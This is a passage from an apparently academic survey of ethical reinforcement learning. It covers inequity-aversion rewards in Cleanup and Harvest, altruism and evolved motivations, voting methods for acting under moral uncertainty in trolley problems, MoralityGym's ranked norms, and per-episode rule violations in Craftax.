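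The result is harder to extend to other settings. The method works only for two players, where it is clear who defected and whom to punish. In a game about cleaning a river so that apples can grow, the agent played against a selfish learner and could use a beam that temporarily disables the other player. It tried to use the beam more than five times as often as when two cooperative versions played each other. The joint payoff was 16, compared with 18 for the purely cooperative version against the same selfish learner and 14 for two selfish learners. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Morri and colleagues conclude that punishment helps less when the main difficulty is coordination.

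The hostile policy also raises an ethical concern, because it gives the agent a direct incentive to make the other player worse off, whereas tit-for-tat only withholds cooperation. Someone who wants an agent to be kind might hesitate to train it to harm others deliberately, even with a rule that limits when it may do so.

### Virtue as a disposition

The equality and kindness rewards are meant to represent virtue ethics, which is concerned with a person's character before particular acts. For Aristotle, a virtue involves acting and feeling in the right way for the right reasons. *Nicomachean Ethics* distinguishes the virtuous person from the continent one, who does the right thing despite wanting to do otherwise. As *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) explains, the two may perform the same act from different dispositions. A bonus of 5 for each cooperative move depends only on the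 act, so it would be the same for both.

Ghasemi and Crowley argue that virtue in a learning agent should be a disposition of its whole policy that persists when the incentives, partners or context change. They propose testing for this by swapping an agent's partners or reversing its incentives and measuring how much of the good behaviour remains.

The kindness agent would pass this test if only the game's payoffs changed. Its reward doesn't depend on them, so it cooperated in all three games however tempting defection was. But if the designer replaced the kindness bonus with a reward for its game score, continued learning would gradually make it selfish. Anyone designing an incentive test therefore has to specify whether the game's payoffs or the agent's reward will change. The 2023 study can't show what would happen after a change of partner, because every pair learned from scratch. Partners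 did change in the 2024 study, but the agents kept learning from the same moral rewards throughout.

Aristotle's account also raises doubts about the bonus for kindness towards any opponent. He places each virtue between two extremes, as bravery lies between cowardice and recklessness, and holds that judging the right amount takes practical wisdom. Endless generosity to someone who exploits it looks more like an excess than a virtue. The mixed agent has two virtues but lacks practical wisdom, since its fixed weights lead it to cooperate in every situation.

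Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, suggest that virtuous behaviour needs some source besides the reward function. They propose training an agent to maximise

$$\text{expected reward} - \lambda L$$

where $L$ is the average squared difference between the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions and those in a model of virtuous conduct. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent must resemble the model. Their example comes from *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player is a border official who may take bribes to support a family. The model might favour honesty 95% of the time and loyalty 5%. They also suggest letting these proportions depend on the situation, for instance when a family member is dying. Ghasemi and Crowley report that in a later, highly simplified experiment based on the game, the agent's behaviour moved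 closer to the model as $\lambda$ increased.

This makes good behaviour less dependent on a reward for each act, but the agent still maximises one total, so a large enough payoff can outweigh the penalty for departing from the model. A fixed proportion is also an odd standard of honesty, because under the 95% model an agent that was always honest would receive a small penalty, while one that lied at random 5% of the time would receive none. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether any such method can avoid ultimately reducing ethical guidance to a single reward, and suggest that if none can, the limitation may lie in standard reinforcement learning.

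## Shared resources: rewarding agents for fairness

The equality reward in the repeated prisoner's dilemma replaced the agent's own payoff, so two agents that always defected could still earn the maximum. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula that keeps the player's own payoff and subtracts two costs from it. For player $i$ in a group of $N$ players with payoffs $r_1, \dots, r_N$, the utility is

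$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i A_i - \beta_i B_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the average amount by which the other $N-1$ players are ahead of player $i$, counting anyone who is not ahead as 0. $B_i$ is the average amount by which they are behind, counted in the same way. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) turned this formula into a reward for learning agents in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, where they loosely call the two costs envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is usually larger than β, so people mind being behind more than being ahead, but the evidence for this is mixed.

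Suppose three players earn 10, 6 and 2, and each has α = 1 and β = 0.5. The middle player is 4 points behind one player and 4 ahead of the other, so her utility is 6 − 2 − 1 = 3. The richest player's utility is 7 and the poorest player's is −4. The richest player still has no reason to share, because giving a point to the poorest would lower her earnings by 1 and her penalty for being ahead by only 0.75. Sharing would raise her utility only if her β were above 2/3.

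In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, defecting against a cooperator is worth 4 − 4β. Once β exceeds 1/4, that is less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation becomes stable. Envy lowers the value of cooperating with a defector to −4α, while defecting is still worth 1, so mutual defection stays stable however large the two weights are. Inequity aversion makes an agent harder to exploit, but it can't remove mutual defection, which a weight on the other player's payoff could do.

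### Two games about apples

In a longer game, rewards arrive at different times. If one agent eats an apple now and another eats one ten steps later, a comparison at each step would show first one and then the other ahead. Hughes and colleagues therefore replaced the payoffs in the two averages with a running total in which old rewards fade:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here γ is the discount factor and λ controls the fading. If γλ is 0.9, an apple adds 1 to the total when the agent eats it and contributes about 0.35 ten steps later. Every agent could see every other agent's running total.

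They tested the agents in two games that later researchers have used repeatedly. In both, five agents move around a grid, see only the squares near them and earn 1 point for each apple they eat. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only while a separate river is clean enough. Waste keeps building up, and each episode starts with the river too dirty for any apples to grow. An agent has to leave the field to clean the river, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. An empty square with at least three apples nearby has a 5% chance of growing one at each step, a square with one apple nearby has a 0.5% chance, and a square with none never recovers. Each agent does best individually by picking quickly, but a patch stripped bare is gone for the rest of the episode.

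Agents in both games can also fine one another with a beam. Hitting another agent costs the shooter 1 point and the target 50.

### Guilt for cleaning, envy for restraint

Selfish agents did badly in both games, and the formula's two terms, guilt and envy, each solved a different one. In Cleanup, the guilt term helped and the envy term did not. An agent that stays in the field gets ahead of the others, so the guilt term lowers its reward. The quickest way to reduce that penalty is to clean the river so that the others can eat. In groups where all five agents had the guilt term, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. The guilt term worked only when most of the group had it.

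In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, even when all five agents had it. Envy brought a much larger one, and a single envious agent was enough, because it fined agents that took too much. The best results came with α = 5, so in a group of five an envious agent loses 1.25 points per step for each point by which another agent is ahead. If one agent is 4 points ahead and the other three are level, the envious agent loses 5 points by doing nothing. If it fires, it loses 1 point for firing and another 3.75 for being a point behind the other three, a total of 4.75, so firing is immediately better than doing nothing.

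This calculation doesn't depend on how the other agent got ahead, so an agent that picked its apples carefully from a dense patch is as good a target as one that destroyed a patch. Hughes and colleagues suggest reasons why over-harvesters might still receive most of the fines, for instance that agents avoid firing at others that may fire back. But their groups lost a large part of the harvest's value to fines. In a separate test, an agent with fewer apples could press a button that removed the apples its neighbour had not yet collected. Agents with the envy term pressed it even though they gained no apples. This behaviour illustrates the levelling-down objection that philosophers raise against valuing equality for its own sake.

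The guilt and envy terms seem to work partly because they act quickly. The damage from selfish behaviour in these games appears long afterwards, and a learning agent has trouble connecting it to the behaviour. Guilt and envy impose a penalty as soon as one agent pulls ahead. When Hughes and colleagues delayed that penalty, the benefit disappeared.

A selfish agent can exploit agents given only a guilt term, since it can eat while they clean and they have no reason to fine it. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable". A selfish agent risks losing 50 points each time it gets ahead of an envious one. However, Hughes and colleagues measured what whole groups earned, so the experiments don't show how much a selfish member gained or lost relative to the rest.

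Envy's success in Harvest may also be fragile. Mohamed and colleagues trained inequity-averse agents in groups of seven with a different learning algorithm. The groups averaged a total of −1,935 points, against 211 for selfish agents. Only the beam can produce a loss that large. Results varied enormously between runs, but giving agents a motive to punish is clearly risky, even though it can help.

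### When the agents are not alike

Both terms treat a gap in rewards as a sign that somebody has taken too much. This makes sense only if agents that behave the same way earn the same. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give an example in which they don't. Two prisoners face the usual dilemma, but the second has a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence. Payoffs are years in prison with a minus sign, and the first prisoner's comes first:

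| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If the second prisoner betrays the first, the betrayer serves five years and the victim three. The Fehr–Schmidt formula then assigns guilt to the victim and envy to the betrayer.

Demir and colleagues tested such differences in a version of Harvest with ten agents, in which the beam removes its target from the game for 25 steps. Five agents earned 0.5 points per apple and five earned 1.5. Under the original formula, the low earners were penalised so heavily for falling behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. A related method penalises an agent when the ratio of its rewards to the others' departs from a target. With that method, the low earners kept moving but aimed the beam at the high earners, which narrowed the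 gap.

The proposed remedy is to measure each agent's running total against the lowest and highest totals that the same agent has had:

$$\hat e_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}$$

In the prison example the betrayer now scores 1 and the victim 0, while two cooperators score 2/3 each. Demir and colleagues also gave advantaged agents a heavier social term, by analogy with progressive taxation. In the unequal Harvest game, they set the multiplier by hand to 6 for high earners and 4 for low earners. A third change let agents rely on what they and their visible neighbours knew instead of a global scoreboard. With all three changes, high and low earners both cooperated in Harvest. In a two-player game where taking a coin of the other player's colour harms that player, both agents learned to take only coins of their own colour. Because the changes were tested together, the experiments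 don't show how much each contributed.

Comparing agents with their own past removes one error but can hide unfair differences between them. An agent with 2 points gets a full score if it has never had more, and so does an agent with 20. The comparison therefore ignores the five extra years in the example. That may be right if the sentence reflects a past crime, but the formula would ignore an unjust handicap too. Before choosing what to divide by, a designer has to decide which disadvantages the reward should correct.

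### Judging agents whose rewards are hidden

All of these agents need to know how well the others are doing. Mohamed and colleagues' agents estimate this by applying a model of their own rewards to what they see happening to others. In Cleanup, the inequity-averse version also adds an estimate of what each agent is about to earn. The benevolent agents add the others' average running total, multiplied by a weight, to their own reward. The table gives averages over eight runs with five agents.

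| Agents | Group's total reward | Poorest agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |

Agents that had to estimate rewards did better than agents that saw the true ones, even though they had less information. Mohamed and colleagues argue that the true rewards are misleading, because an agent that has just eaten looks much better off than one that is cleaning, although the cleaner will soon have apples too. With a strong guilt term, agents that saw the true rewards stopped eating. The look-ahead counts the apples the cleaner is likely to get, and it roughly doubled the group's total reward for agents that estimated rewards. Without it, they would have earned less than the agents that saw the true rewards, so the improvement probably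 came from looking ahead rather than from having to estimate.

The look-ahead fails when agents see only a 15×15 window of the map. The inequity-averse group's total fell to zero, although its estimates of other agents' rewards still correlated at 0.98 or higher with the true ones. Agents that knew the true rewards also earned nothing with the look-ahead, but earned 573 without it. An agent can recognise that another agent has eaten an apple but still misjudge that agent's prospects in a part of the map outside its own window.

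Another approach is to infer rewards from behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, note that the same action can reflect a wish to help or to harm. They prove that observing one group isn't generally enough to recover its members' private rewards, even if the observer knows how altruistic each member is. Observing every agent in two sufficiently different groups determines each agent's rewards except for an unknown added constant. This constant doesn't affect predictions of the agents' choices, but it matters for inequity aversion because adding 5 points to one agent's rewards can reverse which agent is ahead.

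### Adding altruism to fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a paper with a 2022 conference date that went online in July 2026, combine concern for the other player's reward with concern for equality. For two players with positive future returns, the agent maximises

$$u = \left(a\,R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

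The weight on the agent's own return is *a*. When ρ is 1, *u* is an ordinary weighted average of the two returns. Lowering ρ increases the penalty for inequality, and as ρ approaches negative infinity, *u* tends to the smaller of the two returns.

In a harder Cleanup game, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs when trained with the combined method. Both cleaned in two of ten runs for inequity-averse pairs, and in none for selfish pairs or pairs rewarded for the average payoff. Agents trained with the combined method earned 0.31 points per step, compared with 0.14 for inequity-averse agents and 0.12 for selfish ones. In Harvest they earned 0.72, compared with 0.43 and 0.49, but this result comes from a single random seed.

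The settings in Cleanup were *a* = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, which make the agent less egalitarian than the method's name suggests. Given a fixed total to divide, it would keep about 26% for itself. It prefers getting 2 points while its partner gets 8, which it values at about 5.5, to getting 5 points each, which it values at 5. Two such agents can end up roughly equal because each favors the other. A selfish partner could exploit this, and Wei and colleagues report that their agents tend not to punish free riders. They tested the method only in groups whose members all had the same preferences.

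### Evolving the preference instead of writing it

Designers have to search for values of α and β, or *a* and ρ, that work in a particular game. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019; first version 2018) used simulated evolution for this search. A small neural network received every player's running total and produced an extra reward. Its weights mutated, and successful networks replaced less successful ones in a population of 50 agents that played in random groups of five.

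When each agent had its own network, and a network spread if its owner scored well, evolution did not help in Cleanup and helped only a little in Harvest. Selfish networks spread at the expense of generous ones. The method worked when all five players in a game shared one network and that network spread according to the group's total score. Groups then did about as well as those with the hand-written inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues. Separate networks also worked if the experimenters matched cooperative agents with one another.

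Evolution produced different preferences for the two games, much as Hughes and colleagues had found different uses for guilt and envy. The Cleanup network mostly treated other agents' rewards as good. The Harvest network was more complex, with two large weights of opposite sign. Wang and colleagues think these may help stop others from taking too much. The evolved networks scored no higher than the written formula, but the designer did not have to guess the formula's shape. However, the network weights are harder to interpret than α and β.

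Choosing a rule for which networks survive is still a moral choice. Wang and colleagues used the group's total score, which does not reflect how the members share it. When Mohamed and colleagues selected among all their Cleanup agents by total reward, the chosen group earned 1,405 and its poorest member 5. When they used a measure that also rewards balance, the chosen group earned 1,353 and its poorest member 252.

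### Equal reward, equal work and equal need

None of these formulas has a term for effort. Wei and colleagues measured equality of reward and equality of labour separately, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Their inequity-averse pairs in Cleanup averaged 0.60 for reward and only 0.22 for labour, because the agent that did little cleaning mainly left some apples for the one that did more. In Harvest, the selfish pair had the most equal rewards, at 0.99, after both agents helped strip the field. Mohamed and colleagues' inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead shared the cleaning fairly evenly, but as a side effect of comparing rewards.

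The same number of apples may also be worth more to some agents than to others. Mohamed and colleagues ran Cleanup with two agents that earned 2 points per apple and three that earned 1. The agents that estimated rewards ate nearly equal numbers of apples and did similar amounts of cleaning, so the two high-value agents ended with about twice the reward. This is fair if fairness means equal shares of food, but not if it means equal welfare. If the extra point meant that those two agents were hungrier, they arguably should have received more apples, but the reward would also be 2 if they merely enjoyed apples more.

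The period over which rewards are compared also matters. In the Escape Room game used by Mohamed and colleagues, three of five agents must each lose 1 point to hold a lever so that the other two can leave and collect 10 each. The best possible total is 17, and successful groups reached it with the same three agents holding the lever in every episode. The running totals of reward restart with each episode, so they don't reflect the same agents' repeated losses. Mohamed and colleagues then gave the agents a ledger of average rewards across episodes, which reduced the value of further gains to any agent that had been ahead. The lowest-scoring agent's average rose from −1 to about 1.3, but the group's total fell to about 13. The agents now shared the task of holding the lever, but they had no way to agree on whose turn it was, so too many or too few often pulled it at once.

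## Trolley problems: combining moral theories that use different scales

The designers of the mixed agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could put its kindness and equality rewards on a similar scale because they had invented both. This is harder to do with utilitarianism and deontology. A utilitarian might count deaths and a deontologist broken rules, and neither theory specifies how many deaths are as bad as a broken rule.

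Philosophers face this difficulty when they ask how to act under moral uncertainty, which means being unsure which moral theory is right. A person's credence in a theory is their confidence in it, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and their credences add up to 1. In a machine, credences can also represent the share of the public that favours each theory, as in *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026).

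The simplest approach is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example against it. Suppose someone has 49% credence that the members of some animal species matter morally, and can benefit a human very slightly by causing those animals massive harm. This approach would ignore the 49%, which seems reckless.

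The main alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Each theory $i$ gives an action $a$ a score $W_i(a)$, its choiceworthiness, and the agent picks the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_i C_i W_i(a)$$

where $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$. Some philosophers reject this whole approach, because they think that what people ought to do depends on which theory is true and not on how confident they are in it. Even if they are right, a designer who doesn't know which theory is true still has to build something.

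### One theory's units can decide the outcome

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) tested the idea on small grid versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit *X* people unless the agent stands on a switch that diverts the trolley onto one bystander. The utilitarian score counts everyone harmed, while the deontological score counts only harm the agent causes.

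| | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarianism** | −1 | −*X* |
| **Deontology** | −1 | 0 |
| **Deontology, multiplied by ten** | −10 | 0 |

When five people are on the track and the agent has a credence of 0.5 in each theory, switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores −2.5, so the agent switches. If the deontological scores are multiplied by ten, switching scores −5.5 and doing nothing still scores −2.5, so the agent lets the trolley hit the five people. The rescaled deontological theory still ranks actions and gambles in the same order as before.

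In extreme cases, a theory with almost no credence determines the decision. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains one collapsed person, and there is a 50% chance that the left-hand room contains four. Under utilitarianism, the left room scores −1 and the right room −2, because going left saves two people on average. Under deontology, which here requires rescuing the person in plain danger, the left room scores −10,000 and the right room −1,000. With 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in deontology, the weighted totals are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot enters the right-hand room.

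Szabo and colleagues prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is as vulnerable to such fanaticism as their definition allows. They also prove that one of their alternatives, which ranks each action by its credence-weighted median score, is not fanatical at all. But with only two theories, the median is the score from whichever theory has more than half the credence, so the method ignores the other theory, just like the approach that ignored the animals.

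Some pairs of theories have a natural exchange rate. If one theory values only welfare and another values welfare and beauty, it is natural to treat a unit of welfare as equal in both. But Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, points out that even total and average utilitarianism have no obvious exchange rate. If one unit of average well-being counted the same as one unit of total well-being, the average view would hardly affect most choices.

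### Nash voting: theories as players in a game

Ecoffet and Lehman wanted each theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on its units. Their first method, Nash voting, treats the theories as players competing for control of one agent. At each step, every theory casts a vote of any size for or against each available action, and its votes are deducted from a fixed budget that must last the whole episode. The program multiplies each vote by the theory's credence, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. A separate neural network chooses each theory's votes and is trained to maximize that theory's score. The units don't affect the result, because multiplying a theory's scores by ten changes neither its budget nor which votes are best for it.

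Credence multiplies a theory's votes and not its budget because otherwise a theory could gain influence by being split into varieties that agree. Suppose credence set the budgets, and a vote cost the square of its size. Deontology with 40% credence could cast a vote of √0.4, or about 0.63, and would lose to utilitarianism's √0.6, or about 0.77. If the designer then distinguished two varieties of deontology that agreed about the case and gave each 20%, together they could cast 2√0.2, or about 0.89, and win.

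One of Nash voting's two flaws in the experiments was insensitivity to stakes. In the basic trolley problem, each theory spent its whole voting budget on its preferred action, so the theory with more credence won whether the trolley threatened two people or ten. The flaw partly disappeared when an episode contained two trolley problems and the number of people threatened in the second was unknown during the first. Theories then saved votes for the second problem if the first threatened few people.

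The other flaw of Nash voting is that it fails to produce compromises. In the "double" trolley problem, the switch diverts the trolley onto two people, and the agent can also push a large man onto the track to stop it. Utilitarianism scores pushing −1, switching −2 and doing nothing −*X*. Deontology scores them −4, −1 and 0. Switching looks like a reasonable compromise when the credences in the two theories are close, but agents trained with Nash voting always pushed the man or did nothing, apart from minor artefacts. They sometimes switched when each theory's voting policy was trained without information about which opponent it faced, which made tactical voting harder.

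### Variance voting: rescaling the scores first

Variance voting rules out tactics by computing each theory's vote from its scores. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is theory $i$'s estimate of the total score that will follow from action $a$ in state $s$, its vote is

$$\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i(s)$ is the theory's average estimate over the available actions, and $\sigma_i$, the typical spread of its estimates around that average, is the square root of their mean variance across the states the agent encounters. Multiplying a theory's scores by ten multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by ten, so the vote stays the same. The agent again multiplies votes by credences and adds them up. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argued that equalising variance is the most plausible way to give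 theories equal influence. Ecoffet and Lehman extended the idea to sequences of actions.

For a single choice in the double trolley problem, with ten people on the main track, the votes are:

| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian vote** | 0.83 | 0.58 | −1.41 |
| **Deontological vote** | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| **Total at equal credence** | −0.27 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

The compromise wins, and Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agents chose it too when the credences were similar.

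Variance voting also responded to the stakes in the basic problem, but only because of how Ecoffet and Lehman calculated the variance. With two options, rescaling each choice separately would turn every vote into +1 or −1, however many people were in danger. They instead averaged the variance over episodes in which *X* varied from 1 to 10. In a simplified version with one choice per episode, an agent with equal credence in both theories then switches when *X* is above about 6. If *X* had varied from 1 to 100, the same formula would have raised that threshold to about 58. The range of emergencies in training therefore sets the trade-off between the theories, as the exchange rate did, and has no better moral justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to the philosophical version, which must weight all possible options but has no obvious principled way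 to do so.

### Learning as if one theory were in control

Another flaw comes from the learning algorithm. In a third environment, a guard protects the large man, so the agent must lie to the guard before it can push him. The lie doesn't matter under utilitarianism, while under deontology it is mildly wrong and the push is seriously wrong. Lying without pushing is therefore pointless, but agents often did this when each theory's estimates came from ordinary Q-learning.

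Q-learning values an action by assuming that the best available action will follow. By the utilitarian estimates, the best action after lying is to push the man, so utilitarianism votes strongly for the lie. At the next step, deontology outvotes utilitarianism, and the agent has lied without saving anyone. Ecoffet and Lehman solve this by basing the estimates on the action that the agent actually takes next, after the vote. This change eliminated the pointless lie except in rare cases, which they attribute to unstable training.

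Their experiments illustrate these flaws but are weak evidence of how common the flaws are. They ran each condition once, and Nash voting often failed to stabilize. In unstable cases, they chose the plot they thought best represented the equilibrium. They also constructed an example in which variance voting can never stabilize, because each choice changes which states the agent visits, and this changes the variances in a way that reverses the choice.

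### What voting theory rules out

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, compare theories to voters whose votes count in proportion to their credence. The comparison brings in a famous result from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no deterministic rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

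- No single voter always decides the result.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the rule does not choose B (the Pareto condition).
- Adding a new option never makes the rule switch from one old option to another (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Variance voting meets the Pareto condition but fails independence. Ecoffet and Lehman showed the failure by adding a "doomsday" action that utilitarianism scores −300 and deontology −10. No theory would choose it, but its presence made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously switched. In the simplified version with equal credences, it raises the number of people who must be in danger before the agent switches from about 6 to about 32. The doomsday action stretches the utilitarian scale more than the deontological one, which shrinks the utilitarian vote on the other actions. A designer could delete any action that every theory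 rejects, but a third theory that favoured doomsday would bring the action back, however little credence that theory had.

The doomsday action did not affect Nash voting. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting fails the Pareto condition instead, but they don't prove it. Another method is to choose a theory by lottery, where each theory's chance of winning equals its credence. This avoids Arrow's theorem but never picks a compromise. It is also dangerous if the agent draws again at every step, because a theory with 0.1% credence that favoured doomsday would have a 63% chance of winning at least once in a thousand draws.

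A weighted sum meets all three conditions if the theories share a scale, so these problems arise from the lack of one. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord therefore favour expected choiceworthiness where theories are comparable, and voting methods where theories only rank the options. They reject the voting methods that many voting theorists prefer, which choose any option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote, because all such methods can respond perversely to new evidence. In one example, a commander's credence in a theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4, and the method switches to an option that ranks lower on that theory.

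Gustafsson shows that doing without an exchange rate can also lead to bad plans. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and will soon hear an argument that raises one of them to 0.6. If the argument favours the first theory, the agent will choose between an option worth 5 by that theory and 1 by the other, and an option worth 4 by both. If it favours the second, the 5 and the 1 change places. Rescaling the variance within each choice makes the agent follow the favoured theory and take the first option either way. Whichever theory is true, the argument has a 60% chance of favouring it, so this plan has an expected value of

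$$0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 3.4$$

Always taking the option worth 4 would have been better according to both theories. Averaging the variance over the two possible choices would fix this example. But Gustafsson objects to repairs of this kind because they let options the agent can no longer reach affect what it should do.

Szabo and Modgil accept violations of the Pareto condition, arguing that credence in a moral theory should depend on the circumstances and even on the action. For example, a robot with little time to think should give less credence to a utilitarian score that depends on how long a military blockade will last. Suppose utilitarianism scores two actions 10 and 8, and deontology scores them 2 and 1. If the utilitarian credence is 0.1 for the first action but 0.5 for the second, the totals are 2.8 and 4.5, so the agent picks the second action although both theories prefer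 the first. Szabo and Modgil see this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. But an uncertain forecast is a reason to doubt the facts rather than the theory, so the robot could include that doubt in the utilitarian score and leave the credences unchanged.

### Ranking norms instead of adding them

An agent can avoid exchange rates between moral norms by ranking them. It compares actions by the most important norm first and uses the next only to break ties. Multiplying any norm's scores by ten then doesn't change which action the agent chooses.

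Exact ties are rare when outcomes are uncertain. If the top norm forbids killing, driving a friend to the airport is wrong whenever staying at home carries a slightly lower risk of killing someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approach "implausibly fanatical". One remedy, which again requires an exchange rate, is to cap the total value of lower-priority goods. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, no number of lives saved justifies a certain killing, but enough of them can justify a risk of up to 10%.

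Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, built a benchmark around ranked norms, with 98 trolley-style problems on small grids. The agent has to reach a goal while trolleys threaten people, animals or robots, and it can pull levers or push bystanders. Each norm gives the agent's policy a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means full compliance. Rosen and colleagues arrange the norms in order of priority, in what they call a morality chain, and combine the scores into a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher norm has the weight

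$$\frac{1 + \text{the sum of all lower weights}}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the smallest difference in a norm's score that should matter. With $\beta = 0.01$, two norms have weights of 200 and 1. In a chain of six, the top norm weighs about 20.8 billion times as much as the bottom one, though the tests leave out norms that are irrelevant to a given problem.

In one problem, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it switches the track, and one dies if it pushes him. The table shows the overall score under two chains:

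| | Avoid personal harm first | Minimise deaths first |
|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| **Switch** | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| **Push** | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Under the first chain, letting two more people die lowers the score by only 0.002. A 0.5% chance of pushing someone lowers the score as much as five deaths instead of none. The score ranks the actions correctly for an agent that refuses to push people, but it barely reflects how well the agent follows the second norm. Rosen and colleagues therefore also report each norm separately.

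### How the tested agents did

Rosen and colleagues compared five agents. One moved at random. Another trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the task reward alone, which was mainly 100 points for reaching the goal and −100 for being harmed. Two more, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, maximised the task reward subject to a limit on moral cost, a number that rises with each violation according to the norm's weight. The "shaped" agent trained with PPO on the task reward minus 50 times the moral cost. These are 4 of the 14 combinations of chain and environment:

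| Top norm and situation | Random | Task reward only | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise human harm; one switch | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 |
| Minimise human harm; "Switch7", a more complex layout | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 |
| Avoid personal harm to humans; push or switch | 0.467 | 0.413 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.931 |
| Avoid personal harm to humans; push, switch or self-sacrifice | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 |

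The shaped agent did best in all 14. The random agent beat the agent trained only on the task in 12 and beat PPO-Lagrangian in 13. The task-only agent's failure is unsurprising, since without a moral term it isn't rewarded for going out of its way to pull a lever. PPO-Lagrangian had a limit of 0 on moral cost, which no policy can meet when someone will be harmed whatever the agent does. That limit can't fully explain its failure, though, because CPO had the same limit and did much better.

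The winning agent learned the ranking from an ordinary weighted sum, in which the designer chose both $\beta$ and the multiplier of 50. It was also trained on a penalty built from the same weights that later graded it, so its high scores show that it can learn a given ranking, not that the ranking is good. The lower norms may barely have affected its training. The software has an option to divide the moral penalty by the sum of the weights. With that option on, two more deaths under the first chain above reduce the agent's reward by about 0.1 points, in a task where reaching the goal adds 100.

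Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking also limits how well they can represent tragic dilemmas, in which conflicting norms are equally strong.

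## A survival game: agents that are ethical only on average

Most of the agents described so far maximise expected return, an average over many episodes (separate plays of the game). Such an agent can have a good average and still do great harm in a few episodes. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, used four methods to train agents to follow moral rules and counted the violations in every episode. The methods had similar averages but differed in their worst episodes.

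### Three rules in Craftax

The agents played Craftax, a survival game that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues introduced in *Craftax* (2024). The player gathers materials, makes tools, finds food and water, and fights down through nine floors of caves and dungeons. Each of the 65 achievements is worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points the first time the player completes it in an episode. The player also gains 0.1 points for each point of health it recovers and loses 0.1 for each point of health it loses.

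Singh and colleagues added three rules, each forbidding something that normally helps the player score, and trained each agent on one of them:

- **No Killing:** the agent must not kill cows, bats or snails. They are easy food, but the agent can grow plants instead.
- **Sustainability:** the agent may collect 8 units of wood per episode, and each further unit is a violation.
- **Proportional Force:** the agent must not kill a hostile creature that is more than five squares away.

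Without a moral term, agents averaged 37.1 points, killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes and took about 5 units too much wood. They almost never broke the third rule, Proportional Force, so results on that rule can't show which training method works best.

### The same average, different episodes

Let **G** be the pair of totals for one episode, its points and its violations, and let *u* be a utility function that turns the pair into a single number. A designer can apply *u* after averaging over episodes or before:

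$$\text{utility of the average} = u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]), \qquad \text{average of the utility} = \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$$

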